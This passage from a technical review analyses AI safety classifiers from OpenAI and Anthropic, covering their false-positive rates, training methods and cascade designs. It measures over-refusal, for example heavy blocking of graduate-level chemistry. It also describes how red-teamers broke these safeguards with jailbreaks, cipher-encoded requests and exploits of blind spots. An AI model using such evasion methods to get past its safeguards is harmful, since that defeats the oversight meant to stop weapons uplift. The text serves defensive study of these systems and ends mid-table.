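Classifiers trained on public datasets did badly on OpenAI's traffic. Public examples were usually short and often came from Wikipedia or Twitter, while OpenAI's customers sent much longer texts, many with worked examples for a language model to imitate. The researchers measured AUPRC on live traffic after training on about 90,000 public examples, then after adding the 69,000 synthetic ones, and then after adding 60,000 labelled texts from live traffic.

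| Category | Public data | With synthetic examples | With live traffic as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.698 | 0.726 | 0.943 |
| Hate | 0.417 | 0.551 | 0.843 |
| Harassment | 0.258 | 0.326 | 0.453 |
| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.621 |
| Graphic violence | 0.165 | 0.093 | 0.443 |

In all five categories, the live traffic improved the classifier more than the synthetic examples had. Performance on graphic violence got worse after the synthetic examples were added, so a correction aimed at one category can harm another.

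The team also tried using 100,000 unlabelled live texts. They trained the classifier to represent public and live texts in similar ways, hoping that what it learned from one would apply to the other. When only public texts were labelled, this raised the self-harm score from 0.063 to 0.281. With labelled live traffic, the self-harm score was already 0.621 without the technique, which raised it only to 0.632 and lowered the hate score from 0.843 to 0.818.

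### Later moderation models

OpenAI has kept the same basic method. Its *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) introduced omni-moderation, a classifier based on GPT-4o that handles images as well as text. Its *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a continuing cycle of live data, active learning, expert labels and targeted synthetic examples.

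The new classifier scored 42% better than its predecessor on OpenAI's test in 40 languages. On the company's public, mostly English test set, AUPRC rose from 0.62 for the 2022 classifier to 0.83 for harassment and from 0.74 to 0.88 for violence, but stayed at about 0.8 for hate. Changes in the category definitions may explain some of these differences. On bias, the 2026 document cites only the 2022 experiment with synthetic examples and says the problem may remain.

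OpenAI warns in its developer guide that the classifier can flag a refusal for discussing harmful content. It advises developers to use scores as signals for their own policy instead of blocking automatically, and to expect to recalibrate their thresholds when the underlying model changes.

A more specialised classifier, which OpenAI released in November 2026 to detect images of child sexual abuse, offers clearer evidence about wrong flags. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), the company estimated that it would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than the existing tool while finding roughly as many abusive ones. Nearly all of the flags that disappeared must therefore have been wrong, and precision roughly doubled. The new tool is better at telling abusive images from harmless ones, although the figures don't show how much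 of the improvement came from training on harmless images.

### Editing the policy instead of retraining

A conventional classifier learns the rules from thousands of labelled examples, without being given the written policy, so changing the rules requires new examples and retraining. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presented two downloadable models that instead receive the policy along with each text and reason about how it applies before deciding.

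Suppose a forum for nurses finds its classifier blocking questions about how to treat self-inflicted wounds. With gpt-oss-safeguard, the developer can add a sentence to the policy allowing such questions, and the model applies the exception starting with the next text it classifies. OpenAI uses an internal version, Safety Reasoner, similarly, often launching a product with strict policies and adjusting them as it learns more about the risks.

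A model may not follow a change to its policy text. *SingGuard* (2026) describes this problem and addresses it by training on edited rules, some with added exemptions, and recalculating the correct label after each edit. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) tests whether models follow policy changes by pairing the same image with policies that require opposite decisions. When Chance and Chang told ShieldGemma to allow reclaimed slurs, its scores fell for derogatory uses as well as for reclaimed ones.

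Policy length also puts a practical limit on the number of exceptions. *GPT‑OSS‑Safeguard*, an online guide to writing these policies, advises developers to list safe content as well as violations. It recommends a length of 400 to 600 tokens, although the model can handle about 10,000. At 30 tokens each, ten exceptions would fill half of a 600-token policy.

Park, Kim and Shim (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, tested policy editing on the related task of stopping programmers from sending passwords and confidential information to AI coding tools. They improved the policy for the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model in about 15 minutes by adding ten lines. On 927 test prompts, the system stopped 96.5% of the sensitive ones and wrongly blocked 3.0% of the harmless ones, compared with 60.1% and 1.6% for a one-line instruction. Most of the edits were instructions to block more, such as test passwords in realistic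 formats, so the experiment is better evidence that editing can fix misses than that it can fix false positives. With the same policy, Llama 3.1 8B stopped 64.1% and wrongly blocked 14.7%, so the choice of model also mattered.

Uber's system for customer-facing AI agents is closer to the retraining loop, but Uber edits text instead of training a model. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes two written lists, one of allowed requests and one of blocked requests. Uber runs the system in shadow deployment and adds legitimate requests that are missing from the allowed list. It also looks for overlaps between the lists, because a request that appears to fit both gives the model conflicting instructions. The system reached 95.9% accuracy, compared with 85.7% for a generic language-model classifier, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the edits.

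### Speed, cost and accuracy

*AdaGuard* (Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compares several classifiers on the same hardware. Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard have fixed categories, while gpt-oss-safeguard and the paper's own classifier, also called AdaGuard, read a policy at run time. XSTest is the test described earlier, made up of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

| Classifier | Average F1, five public tests | F1, XSTest | Average time per item |
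|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 74.8% | 88.8% | 0.83 s |
| WildGuard | 78.9% | 93.2% | 1.44 s |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, low reasoning | 91.2% | 89.4% | 8.12 s |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, medium reasoning | 90.6% | 89.6% | 22.12 s |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, high reasoning | 82.8% | 83.0% | 62.97 s |
| AdaGuard, no reasoning | 89.8% | 87.3% | 2.64 s |
| AdaGuard, full reasoning | 90.0% | 91.7% | 11.55 s |

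At its lowest reasoning setting, gpt-oss-safeguard had the best average F1 score but took about ten times as long as Llama Guard 3. More reasoning made it slower without making it more accurate. WildGuard did best on XSTest, so a classifier doesn't need to read a policy to do well on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, though reasoning did help AdaGuard on the same benchmark. F1 combines misses and false positives, so these scores don't directly measure how much harmless text a classifier would block.

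The delay depends heavily on the setup. Park and colleagues measured a median delay of 0.67 seconds with the same gpt-oss-safeguard model on a different service. *Jev-Guard* (2026), which checks AI agents' actions against an editable policy, reports about 0.24 seconds for a full review.

Computing power is another constraint. OpenAI said that safety reasoning had used as much as 16% of total computing power in some recent launches. To reduce this, the company uses small, fast classifiers to choose which texts the reasoning model reviews.

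OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) also tested the models on several policies at once, counting an answer as correct only if every decision was right. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 46.3%, the smaller one 43.6% and Safety Reasoner 52.2%. Under this scoring, a model that judged each of five policies correctly 86% of the time, independently, would score only 47%. OpenAI found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels could outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and suggested that dedicated training may be worthwhile for complex risks.

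A developer can use both methods. Adding an exception to the policy can unblock a harmless category quickly, and the reasoning model can then label examples of that category for retraining a faster classifier. People would still need to check a sample of those labels, since the faster classifier would learn any mistakes in them.

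## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers: adding the harmless categories that an earlier version refused (2025)

Anthropic also starts from a written policy, its constitution, but it trains its classifiers on examples generated from the policy instead of giving them the policy with each request. In January 2025, Sharma and colleagues reported that adding harmless categories to the constitution and retraining the classifiers reduced false positives.

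Anthropic invited outside testers to attack a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet against questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more, none of them found a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all the forbidden questions. But the prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The next version refused far less, though it's hard to tell how much of the improvement came from retraining on harmless categories that an earlier version had refused.

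### From a list of categories to training examples

The published constitution covers chemical weapons. Its list of harmful categories consists of ways to acquire, produce and weaponise the most tightly restricted chemicals and to get around the controls on them. The list of harmless categories is much longer and has three groups.

| Group of harmless categories | Examples |
|---|---|
| Harmless chemistry | Household chemicals, fireworks, food preservation, school laboratory work |
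| Harmful requests outside chemistry | Phishing scams, counterfeit money, computer viruses |
| Harmless requests outside chemistry | Gardening advice, film reviews, making a sandwich |

Phishing is labeled "harmless" because this classifier is meant to block only content about chemical weapons. The guarded model's training or another safeguard must handle phishing requests. Without phishing examples labeled this way in its training data, the classifier might learn to flag anything that sounds criminal.

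Some of the harmless categories use wording from the harmful ones. The harmful list includes scaling up production and developing release systems, and the harmless list includes "Scaling up production of agriculture" and "Developing release systems for a computer program". These entries make more sense as harmless look-alikes than as descriptions of what people ask a chatbot, and their purpose is much the same as that of Jigsaw's Wikipedia passages containing the word "gay".

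Sharma and colleagues generated the examples with a "helpful-only" model, which Anthropic had trained to answer requests but had not trained to refuse harmful ones. The model wrote prompts for each category, then wrote both harmful and harmless answers to them. A second model removed off-topic text and accidental refusals, because a refusal labeled as a harmful answer would train the classifier to treat refusals as harmful.

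This makes the classifier easier to correct. If it keeps blocking questions about garden pesticides, Anthropic can add one harmless category instead of finding such questions in live traffic and paying annotators to label them, as OpenAI did. The drawback is that a language model writes the examples, which may differ from what gardeners actually ask.

Sharma and colleagues also trained the classifiers on ordinary harmless text that didn't come from the constitution. Their public summary describes this text as a fixed set of harmless queries from a contractor. They used no production data for it, although they tested the finished classifiers on a sample of Claude.ai conversations. OpenAI had found that labelled live traffic improved its moderation classifier far more than synthetic examples did, so leaving out production data may have made Anthropic's classifiers less accurate. A year later,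 Cunningham and colleagues suggested that data more representative of production traffic might improve the classifiers.

### Training on whole answers and setting the thresholds

The output classifier has to judge an unfinished answer, but each training example has only one label, for the whole answer. Let *y* be that label (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless) and *p*ₜ the classifier's estimate, after *t* tokens, that the full answer will be harmful. Training adds up the error at every position:

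loss = Σₜ BCE(*y*, *q*ₜ) + λ × (error in predicting the next token)

BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is a standard penalty that grows steeply when the classifier is confident and wrong. The second term, weighted by λ, keeps the classifier practised at modelling language. At the start of training, *q*ₜ is simply *p*ₜ. Over the first three-quarters of training it shifts gradually to the highest estimate so far:

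*q*ₜ = (1 − ω)*p*ₜ + ω max(*p*₁, …, *p*ₜ), with ω rising from 0 to 1

The running maximum matches how the classifier is used, since one high score stops the answer for good. It also increases the training penalty for over-refusal. If a harmless answer of 500 tokens gets a score of 0.95 at token 40, that score raises the loss at every later position, even if the other scores are low. Sharma and colleagues found that the running maximum improved performance but could make training unstable, so they introduced it gradually.

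When they set the thresholds after training, they kept false positives within three limits:

- an increase of at most 0.5 percentage points on WildChat conversations with several turns;
- a rate of at most 5% on WildChat conversations with a single turn;
- an increase of at most 5 percentage points on OR-Bench, a public collection of harmless requests that look harmful.

The 5% limits are loose for a product people use every day. None of the three limits applies specifically to chemists, so the procedure could produce thresholds that block a lot of advanced chemistry as long as they let other conversations through.

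The input classifier would block some harmless requests no matter what examples Anthropic added. Anthropic instructs it to flag every attempt to teach the model a cipher or a new language, whatever the content, because attackers use codes to hide harmful requests. The classifier may therefore block a novelist who explains an invented language to Claude. A harmless category for invented languages would contradict this rule, so Anthropic would have to change the rule first.

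### The evidence for the loop

Sharma and colleagues originally described the loop in a single sentence in an appendix. They reported that, in preliminary experiments, they could reduce false positives by retraining with added harmless categories "that a previous version of the classifier tended to over-refuse on". They didn't say how much false positives fell, how many rounds they ran, which categories they added or how they found them. They also didn't compare the result with a classifier retrained in some other way.

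In a list of practical tips, Sharma and colleagues also say that refining the harmless categories reduces false positives, and they advise developers to update the constitution regularly when tests reveal weaknesses. They warn that they had not tested every tip in controlled experiments. The paper therefore shows that Anthropic's researchers tried the loop and thought it worked. Their opinion is some evidence, since they had built the system and seen the results, but the paper doesn't give other developers a way to estimate the benefit.

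A proper test would need at least two retrained classifiers. One would get examples from the over-refused categories and the other an equal number of harmless examples from categories chosen at random, as in Jigsaw's 2018 experiment. Both would have to catch the same share of attacks. Measuring over-refusal on related subjects that the new categories don't mention would also help. If adding a pesticides category also stopped the classifier from blocking questions about paint stripper, retraining would be fixing a general error, and a developer would need fewer rounds of it.

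### What happened without the harmless categories

The closest controlled test removed harmless categories instead of adding them. Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers without any synthetic data from the harmless constitution but kept the fixed pool of ordinary harmless text. Including the harmless-constitution data improved robustness by over 40% at fixed limits on false positives.

The harmless data contributes to that result by reducing over-refusal. Without harmless chemistry examples, the classifier might give many ordinary chemistry questions a score of 0.9. To stay within the limit on false positives, the developer would have to set the threshold at, say, 0.95, and would miss every attack that scored lower. If training on harmless chemistry reduced those questions' scores to 0.3, the developer could lower the threshold to 0.5 and catch many more attacks. Sharma and colleagues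 give a similar explanation.

The experiment doesn't measure how far false positives would fall if the share of attacks caught stayed the same. It also compares having a harmless constitution with having none, whereas the loop adds a few categories to an existing list. The first forty categories may well help more than the next five, or the next five may help more because they target known errors.

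In a second experiment, the researchers removed one of the three groups at a time and retrained. Removing any group worsened performance, especially for the output classifier, and no single group mattered most for both classifiers. Even examples of gardening advice and phishing scams helped a classifier whose only subject was chemical weapons. This suggests that developers should also look for harmless examples beyond the subjects closest to the forbidden one.

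Neither experiment fully separates the effect of the harmless examples' content from the effect of their number. Removing a group of examples leaves less training data, and Sharma and colleagues don't describe replacing those examples with other harmless text. In other tests, they found that classifiers trained on more data were more robust.

A test with an untrained classifier comes closer to the loop in one respect, because it used the classifier's own mistakes. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet written instructions for the task, collected the training examples it misclassified, and added some of them to the instructions with the correct labels, half of them harmful and half harmless. Adding more examples generally improved robustness at fixed limits on false positives. But the gain came from correcting misses as well as false positives, and the longer instructions meant each check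 required more computation. A smaller model trained on the constitution's data still did better.

### From 44% of traffic to 0.38 percentage points

The paper gives three refusal figures for Claude.ai, and each measures something different.

| System | What it blocks | Figure | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | about 44% | Share of traffic refused |
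| Improved method, prototype's constitution | The same | about 1.74% | False-positive rate |
| Improved method, new constitution | Chemical weapons only | 0.38 points | Increase in refusals over the unguarded model |

The first two rows are the fairest comparison because they cover the same forbidden subjects. Between them, the rate fell by a factor of about 25. The later drop from 1.74% to 0.38 points may partly reflect a narrower scope, since the last system screened only for chemical weapons and was therefore less likely to flag a question about viruses or reactors.

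Even the fall from 44% to 1.74% had several causes. Between the prototype and the improved classifiers, Sharma and colleagues expanded the harmless constitution, reset the thresholds, added training data, rewrote it in more ways, tuned the training settings and switched the starting model from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku. (They describe the harmless constitution as expanded in one place and newly included in another, so it isn't clear how much of one the prototype had.) They did not measure how each change affected false positives, so the fall can't be attributed to the added categories, let alone to repeated rounds of adding them.

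Higher thresholds alone probably don't explain the drop in refusals. The researchers replayed a random tenth of the prompts from the testing programme against several systems. Attacks succeeded about 14% of the time against Claude without classifiers and 0.5% with the prototype's two classifiers. The improved version let through even fewer, so it was probably better at telling harmful content from harmless content. But the comparison favours the new version, because the testers had designed their prompts to beat the prototype.

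In a later test, in February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by classifiers for chemical weapons. According to Sharma and colleagues, the system resisted attacks for five days, and then four participants got answers to all eight forbidden questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. An automatic grader told participants whether their answers were detailed enough, which would have given them more help than a real attacker could expect. The breaches are a reason not to treat the prototype's results as evidence about later versions, but they don't show that cutting refusals made the system weaker, because the two tests differed in their questions, participants and feedback.

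The 0.38-point increase is uncertain because it amounts to about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations. Anthropic's summary describes the increase as not statistically significant, but the classifiers probably added some refusals. If both systems handled the same 5,000 conversations, as the paper's description suggests, adding classifiers could only increase refusals, and the uncertainty is about how many. Treating the 19 as a random count gives a range of roughly 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points, or 2,000 to 6,000 extra refusals per million conversations.

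Anthropic first used the classifiers to protect a released model in May 2025, with Claude Opus 4, and said at the time that they might still occasionally affect legitimate queries. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), the deployed classifiers were smaller than those in the public test and had a lower target for false positives, and they might be less robust as a result.

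In September 2025, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.5* announced that false positives had fallen by a factor of ten since the company first described the classifiers, and by a factor of two since May. If the starting point was the 0.38-point increase, the new rate would be about 0.04%, close to the 0.05% flag rate that Cunningham and colleagues measured for a later system that December. The announcement doesn't explain how Anthropic reduced false positives or whether the reduction was the same for all kinds of users. In January 2026, Anthropic described the original increase as a trade-off that had made the model more frustrating to use.

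### Why chemists fared worse

The chemical-weapons classifiers were much more obtrusive for people working in chemistry than for most users.

| Material | Share blocked by the classifiers |
|---|---|
| Random Claude.ai conversations | 0.38 points more than without classifiers |
| Chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad academic test | 1.50% |
| Chemistry-related WildChat conversations | 3.4%, beyond the model's own refusals |
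| Chemistry questions from GPQA, a graduate-level test | 26.05% |

If blocks were independent, someone who asked ten questions like those in GPQA would have only about a 5% chance of getting all ten past the classifiers. Yet these users barely affect the average. If one conversation in a thousand involved chemistry at this level, blocking 26% of them would add only 0.026 percentage points to the overall rate. Fixing the problem completely would then lower the headline figure from 0.38 to about 0.35 percentage points, so a developer watching only that figure would have little reason to notice the problem.

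The WildChat result may slightly overstate the problem. To find the conversations, Sharma and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet whether anyone in them was requesting information about chemistry, and kept those where its confidence was at least 99%. They didn't ask it whether the requests were harmless, so a few of the blocks may have been correct. This can't explain the GPQA result, because GPQA consists of exam questions.

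Sharma and colleagues think the main cause is that the classifiers don't understand difficult chemistry well enough, since larger ones generally did better. But they made this comparison with robustness fixed at only 20%, whereas the full system stopped more than 95% of attacks. A classifier that has to catch nearly everything needs a lower threshold, and the advantage of size might be larger or smaller there. Larger classifiers also need more computing, and switching to a smaller starting model helped bring the extra computing down to 23.7%.

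Gaps in the harmless constitution may be another cause. Almost all of its forty or so chemistry categories concern everyday life or schoolwork. Chromatography and nanomaterials are among the most technical, and no category covers, for example, how a pharmaceutical chemist plans a synthesis. Questions that use the vocabulary of a research laboratory would therefore have appeared mostly among the harmful examples in the synthetic data. If that is why the classifiers flagged them, adding graduate-level harmless categories should help even without a larger classifier, and the loop is meant to reveal such gaps.

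Anthropic reported a result in biology that fits this explanation. When it retrained a classifier on variations of known attacks, the success rate of later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%, but false positives on GPQA's biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic thought the classifier had probably begun to block more general biology, and that generating more advanced harmless biology examples could likely counteract this, but it gave no results for that remedy. If only the training data changed, the classifier's size can't explain the increase, so the data must account for at least some of the errors.

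### When "harmless" examples come too close

The obvious response is to add harmless examples that resemble harmful ones as closely as possible. Sharma and colleagues found that this can backfire.

The researchers used a language model to invent new attacks and added the successful ones to the training data as harmful examples. At first they included every attack that drew a harmful-looking answer, and the resulting classifiers refused too many harmless prompts. Many of these attacks had not obtained an answer to the forbidden question, and the exchanges were only loosely related to it, so they added noise. The researchers then kept only attacks whose answers overlapped enough with a helpful-only model's answers.

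To balance the automated attacks in the training data, the researchers added a similar number of harmless conversations about dangerous subjects, such as how civilians can protect themselves from chemical weapons or whether international law bans them. The attacks and these conversations together generally made up less than 2% of the training data. Including data from automated attacks improved the classifiers for the broader range of weapons. The researchers left out both the attacks and the harmless conversations when training the chemical-weapons classifiers, because preliminary tests showed that the supposedly harmless examples were too similar to the harmful categories and made the training data noisier.

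Suppose the training data contains a hundred nearly identical questions about a nerve agent, half labelled harmful and half harmless. The best the classifier can do is give them all a score of about 0.5, so any threshold will either block the legitimate questions or let the dangerous ones through. More examples of the same kind won't help, because the labels are inconsistent.

The constitution makes such conflicts easy to create. One of its harmless categories is "very basic or vague information about chemical weapons", and a language model asked to write examples may include slightly too much detail to count as basic. Such an example may belong under one of the harmful headings while carrying a harmless label. Enough of these examples would train the classifier to miss real requests for help with a weapon.

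Sharma and colleagues advise developers to check that their harmless examples don't approach the boundary between harmless and harmful content. That advice is sensible for data that a model has written with little supervision, but it fits poorly with the retraining loop. The categories that a classifier over-refuses are often the ones nearest the boundary, and examples far from it may not correct the error. The developer therefore has to define the boundary more precisely before generating more data, which requires people who know the subject. When Anthropic rewrote the constitution for Claude Fable 5's biology classifier in 2026, it consulted experts inside and outside the company about the harmless uses the classifier should allow.

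## Constitutional Classifiers++: fewer false refusals through a second check (2026)

A developer can also reduce over-refusals without adding harmless categories to the training data, by having a stronger classifier check suspicious requests before the system refuses them. Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic published such a design in January 2026. A classifier that uses very little compute screens all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to one that uses more, and the system combines their scores to decide whether to refuse.

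Cunningham and colleagues had other reasons for the change besides over-refusal. The 2025 output classifier judged answers without seeing the question, and attackers had learned to exploit this. The "exchange classifier" that replaced the older pair of classifiers reads both the question and the answer. It resisted attacks better but used 50% more compute, and they added the lightweight first stage mainly to reduce that.

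### Why the first stage can make more mistakes

With a single classifier, every false positive is a refusal, but in a two-stage system, or cascade, a first-stage false positive that the second stage corrects adds only some computation. Out of a million queries, the Anthropic system would escalate about 55,000 to the second stage and refuse about 500, so the second stage lets through roughly 99% of what it receives.

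The false-positive rate of the whole system is a product:

false-positive rate = *f*₁ × *f*₂

Here *f*₁ is the share of harmless requests that the first stage escalates, and *f*₂ is the share of those that the system then refuses. The second share is usually higher than the stronger classifier's error rate on ordinary traffic, because the requests that reach it look dangerous.

Suppose the stronger classifier alone would wrongly flag 0.1% of harmless requests. If its mistakes were independent of the first stage's, having the first stage clear 94.5% of traffic beforehand would cut the rate to 0.0055%. If it made mistakes only on requests that the first stage also flagged, the rate would stay at 0.1%. A cascade therefore always refuses less than its first stage would alone, but it improves on the stronger classifier only to the extent that the two make different mistakes.

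Misses, however, add up across the two stages. If the first stage catches 99% of harmful requests and the second catches 95% of those, the system catches about 94%. The second stage checks only what the first one flags, so Cunningham and colleagues set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks in their test collections, which inevitably flags a lot of harmless traffic too.

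*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a related design with two thresholds. A lightweight classifier decides requests that score above the upper threshold or below the lower one, and passes only the rest to a language model. This saves compute, but a harmless request that scores above the upper threshold gets no second check. In Anthropic's system, every request the first stage flags gets a second check, however high its score.

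### A classifier inside the guarded model

In the first version of the cascade, the first stage was a language model about a third the size of the second. It escalated about 10% of traffic to the second stage but used 77% of the cascade's compute, because it processed all traffic.

Cunningham and colleagues replaced it with a linear probe, which does no reading of its own. As the guarded model processes each token, it computes thousands of internal numbers, called activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

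*z*ₜ = *w* · *a*ₜ + *b*

Here *a*ₜ is the list of activations at token *t*, *w* is the list of weights and *b* is a constant. A standard function converts the score *z*ₜ into a probability, so that 0 becomes 50%, 3 becomes about 95% and −3 becomes about 5%. The probe adds almost no computation because the guarded model has already computed the activations. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, the researchers estimated that the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

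Two changes to the probe's training reduce false alarms from isolated tokens. The first is to average each raw score with those of the 15 tokens before it:

*z̄*ₜ = (*z*ₜ + *z*ₜ₋₁ + … + *z*ₜ₋₁₅) / 16

If the word "nerve" in an anatomy lesson scores 8 and the 15 tokens before it score −4, the word alone would have a 99.97% probability of harm, but the average score is −3.25, or about 4%. Harmful instructions keep scoring high over many tokens, so averaging lowers their scores much less. In deployment, the system uses a running average that gives recent tokens more weight and requires storing only one number.

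The second change is a weighted loss. The loss still adds up the errors at every position, as in the 2025 system, but the positions now count unequally:

loss = Σₜ *w*ₜ × BCE(*y*, *p*ₜ), with *w*ₜ = exp(*z̄*ₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(*z̄*ₛ/τ)

Here *y* is the label for the whole exchange, *p*ₜ is the probability from the averaged score, and BCE is the penalty for confident mistakes described earlier. τ controls how unequal the weights are, and Cunningham and colleagues set it to 1. If ten of the 100 positions in a harmless answer score 3 and the rest score −4, those ten receive over 99% of the weight, compared with 10% with equal weights, so training concentrates on the positions that would have caused the refusal.

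The weighting also stops the probe from learning to score harmless openings as suspicious. Two training answers might begin with the same paragraph on laboratory safety, but only one goes on to give instructions for a weapon. If every position had equal weight, the conflicting labels would push the score for the shared paragraph towards 50%. Because the weighting makes low-scoring positions hardly count, the probe can score the paragraph as harmless and still flag the instructions when they appear.

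Each change reduced the success rate of recorded attacks, and the two together worked best. They also beat the running maximum that Sharma and colleagues had used in training. All these comparisons kept the refusal rate on WildChat at 0.1%, so they measure missed attacks, but a developer could use the improvement to reduce false positives instead. Averaging over many more than 16 tokens made the results worse.

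### Averaging two opinions

When the probe's score passes the first threshold, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, scores the exchange as well. The final score is a weighted average of the two raw scores:

*z* = 0.55 × *z*(probe) + 0.45 × *z*(classifier)

If a harmless question about purifying an enzyme scores 3 on the probe and −5 on the classifier, the weighted average is −0.6, which corresponds to a probability of about 35%, and a threshold of 50% would let it through. If the system refused whenever either score was high, it would block the question. If it refused only when both scores were high, it would let the question through, but it would also let through an attack that scored 4 on the probe and −0.5 on the classifier. The weighted average for that attack is about 2, so a system that used the average would refuse it.

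Averaging helps most when the two classifiers make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues compared how pairs of classifiers ranked about 7,000 recorded exchanges from attack tests. The rankings from the probe and the Haiku classifier agreed less than those from two language-model classifiers, even though all were trained on the same kind of data. Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two language-model classifiers. The researchers didn't make the same comparison on harmless requests, so the evidence that the probe and the Haiku classifier have different false positives is indirect.

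### From 0.38% to 0.05%

Anthropic presented the final system as an 87% drop in refusals of harmless queries, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The two figures measure different things.

| | 0.38% | 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| What it counts | Refusals added to the model's own | All queries that the system flagged |
| Forbidden subjects | Chemical weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
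| Sample | 5,000 conversations | A month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, in shadow deployment |

Some of these differences make the new system look worse than it is. Its figure includes correct flags and flags on requests the model would have refused anyway, and the system screens for more subjects. However, the unit of counting may make it look better than it is. If a "query" is a single request and not a whole conversation, someone who makes ten requests has up to ten times the 0.05% chance of a refusal.

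Cunningham and colleagues also published figures for four systems, including their own version of the last-generation pair, and these give a better comparison.

| System | Share of production traffic refused | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack attempts | Computing cost (last generation = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-generation pair | 0.073% | 0.0187 | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 0.038% | 0.0089 | 150 |
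| Two-stage cascade, no probe | 0.036% | 0.0088 | 27.8 |
| Final system, with probe | 0.050% | 0.0051 | 3.5 |

On these figures, the refusal rate fell by about a third between the last generation and the final system, from 0.073% to 0.05%. Most of the drop from 0.38% seems to have happened before Anthropic added the second check. Higher thresholds are one likely reason, because Cunningham and colleagues set the last-generation pair to refuse only 0.1% of WildChat, well below the limits that Sharma and colleagues used.

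The exchange classifier and the cascade without a probe have the lowest refusal rates, which are almost the same. This suggests that the cascade's first stage removed few of the second stage's false positives, as one would expect if two similar language models flag the same requests. The comparison is rough because the researchers also upgraded the second-stage classifier. The mix of users may have differed as well, since the rates come from each system's first week in production, according to an appendix (the main text gives a month for the final system).

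Compared with the cascade, the final system refuses about 140 more queries per million but uses an eighth of the compute. It also had the lowest rate of serious vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. Testers found one in about 198,000 attempts. At the cascade's rate, they would have found 1.7 on average, and one or none about half the time, so the evidence that the final system is more robust than the cascade is weak. The evidence that it is more robust than the last-generation pair is somewhat stronger, because at that pair's rate testers would have found 3.7 on average.

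### Harmless science

In tests, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did, though Cunningham and colleagues give no figure. This could explain why the final system refuses more than the cascade, since the probe contributes slightly more than half of the final score. If so, the extra refusals would fall mainly on scientists, who already fared worst under the 2025 system.

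The second check helps a scientist only if the Haiku classifier scores the request as harmless. Both classifiers learned from synthetic data based on a constitution. If its harmless categories leave out some kind of research, both may give requests about it a high score, in which case the average will be high too. The developer still has to change the training data to correct a shared mistake. Cunningham and colleagues left this to future work, suggesting targeted synthetic examples to teach the classifiers the boundary between harmful and harmless requests.

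A probe also adds work to each round of retraining. Its weights work only on one guarded model's activations, so Anthropic needs a new probe and threshold whenever it changes the model, even if the list of harmless categories stays the same.

### OpenAI's two-tier biology monitor

Six months earlier, in July 2025, OpenAI described a two-stage monitor it had put into use for ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and operate software. The first stage is a fast classifier that decides only whether a text is about biology. If it is, a slower reasoning model compares it with a written list of biological threats and blocks weapons work and high-risk dual-use help. General scientific explanations are supposed to pass.

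| Tier | Share of target content caught (recall) | Precision | Test material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | 96.0% | 73.7% | Text resembling production traffic |
| Reasoning monitor | 83.8% | 64.7% | Deliberately difficult biology cases |

About a quarter of what the topic classifier escalated wasn't about biology. Those errors use some extra computing but don't block anyone by themselves. The reasoning monitor's errors can block users, and about 35% of the items it flagged in the test were ones it should have allowed. OpenAI acknowledged that it had favoured catching harm over precision and that the monitor would sometimes block safe uses.

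The 64.7% isn't an estimate of precision on live traffic, because the test consisted of borderline dual-use questions and attacks that an earlier version had missed. Most real biology questions are easier to recognise as harmless, which would raise precision, but harmful requests are much rarer in live traffic, which would lower it. OpenAI didn't publish the share of ordinary biology questions that the monitor blocks.

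The first tier sorts by topic, so it protects some users from false refusals much better than others. The monitor blocks a novelist's request only if the topic classifier misclassifies it as biology and the reasoning model then labels it dangerous. Nearly all of a biologist's requests reach the reasoning model, so the first tier gives biologists almost no protection from that model's errors. Anthropic's probe screens for signs of harm rather than for a topic, so in principle it can let routine biology through at the first stage.

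In August 2025, OpenAI used the same monitor for GPT-5 without testing it again. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a larger change. OpenAI added classifiers that read the guarded model's activations, as Anthropic's probe does. For higher-risk uses, a suspicious pattern pauses the answer while a separate check decides whether the content is harmful. If it isn't, the answer resumes, so a false alarm at the first stage only delays the answer.

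OpenAI reported that the whole system caught 94.8% of the harmful biology content in a new, difficult test, but did not report precision this time. It published over-refusal scores only for the model without the monitor. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the series, handled 98.9% of harmless advanced biology requests without over-refusing, up from 91.7% for GPT-5.5. Users would see the full benefit only if the monitor didn't block the same requests.

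An outside test of the next model, GPT-6 Astra, gives a better idea of what users experience. According to OpenAI's September 2026 system card, the nonprofit SecureBio tested the model with its safeguards on and counted both blocks and answers that avoided the question.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
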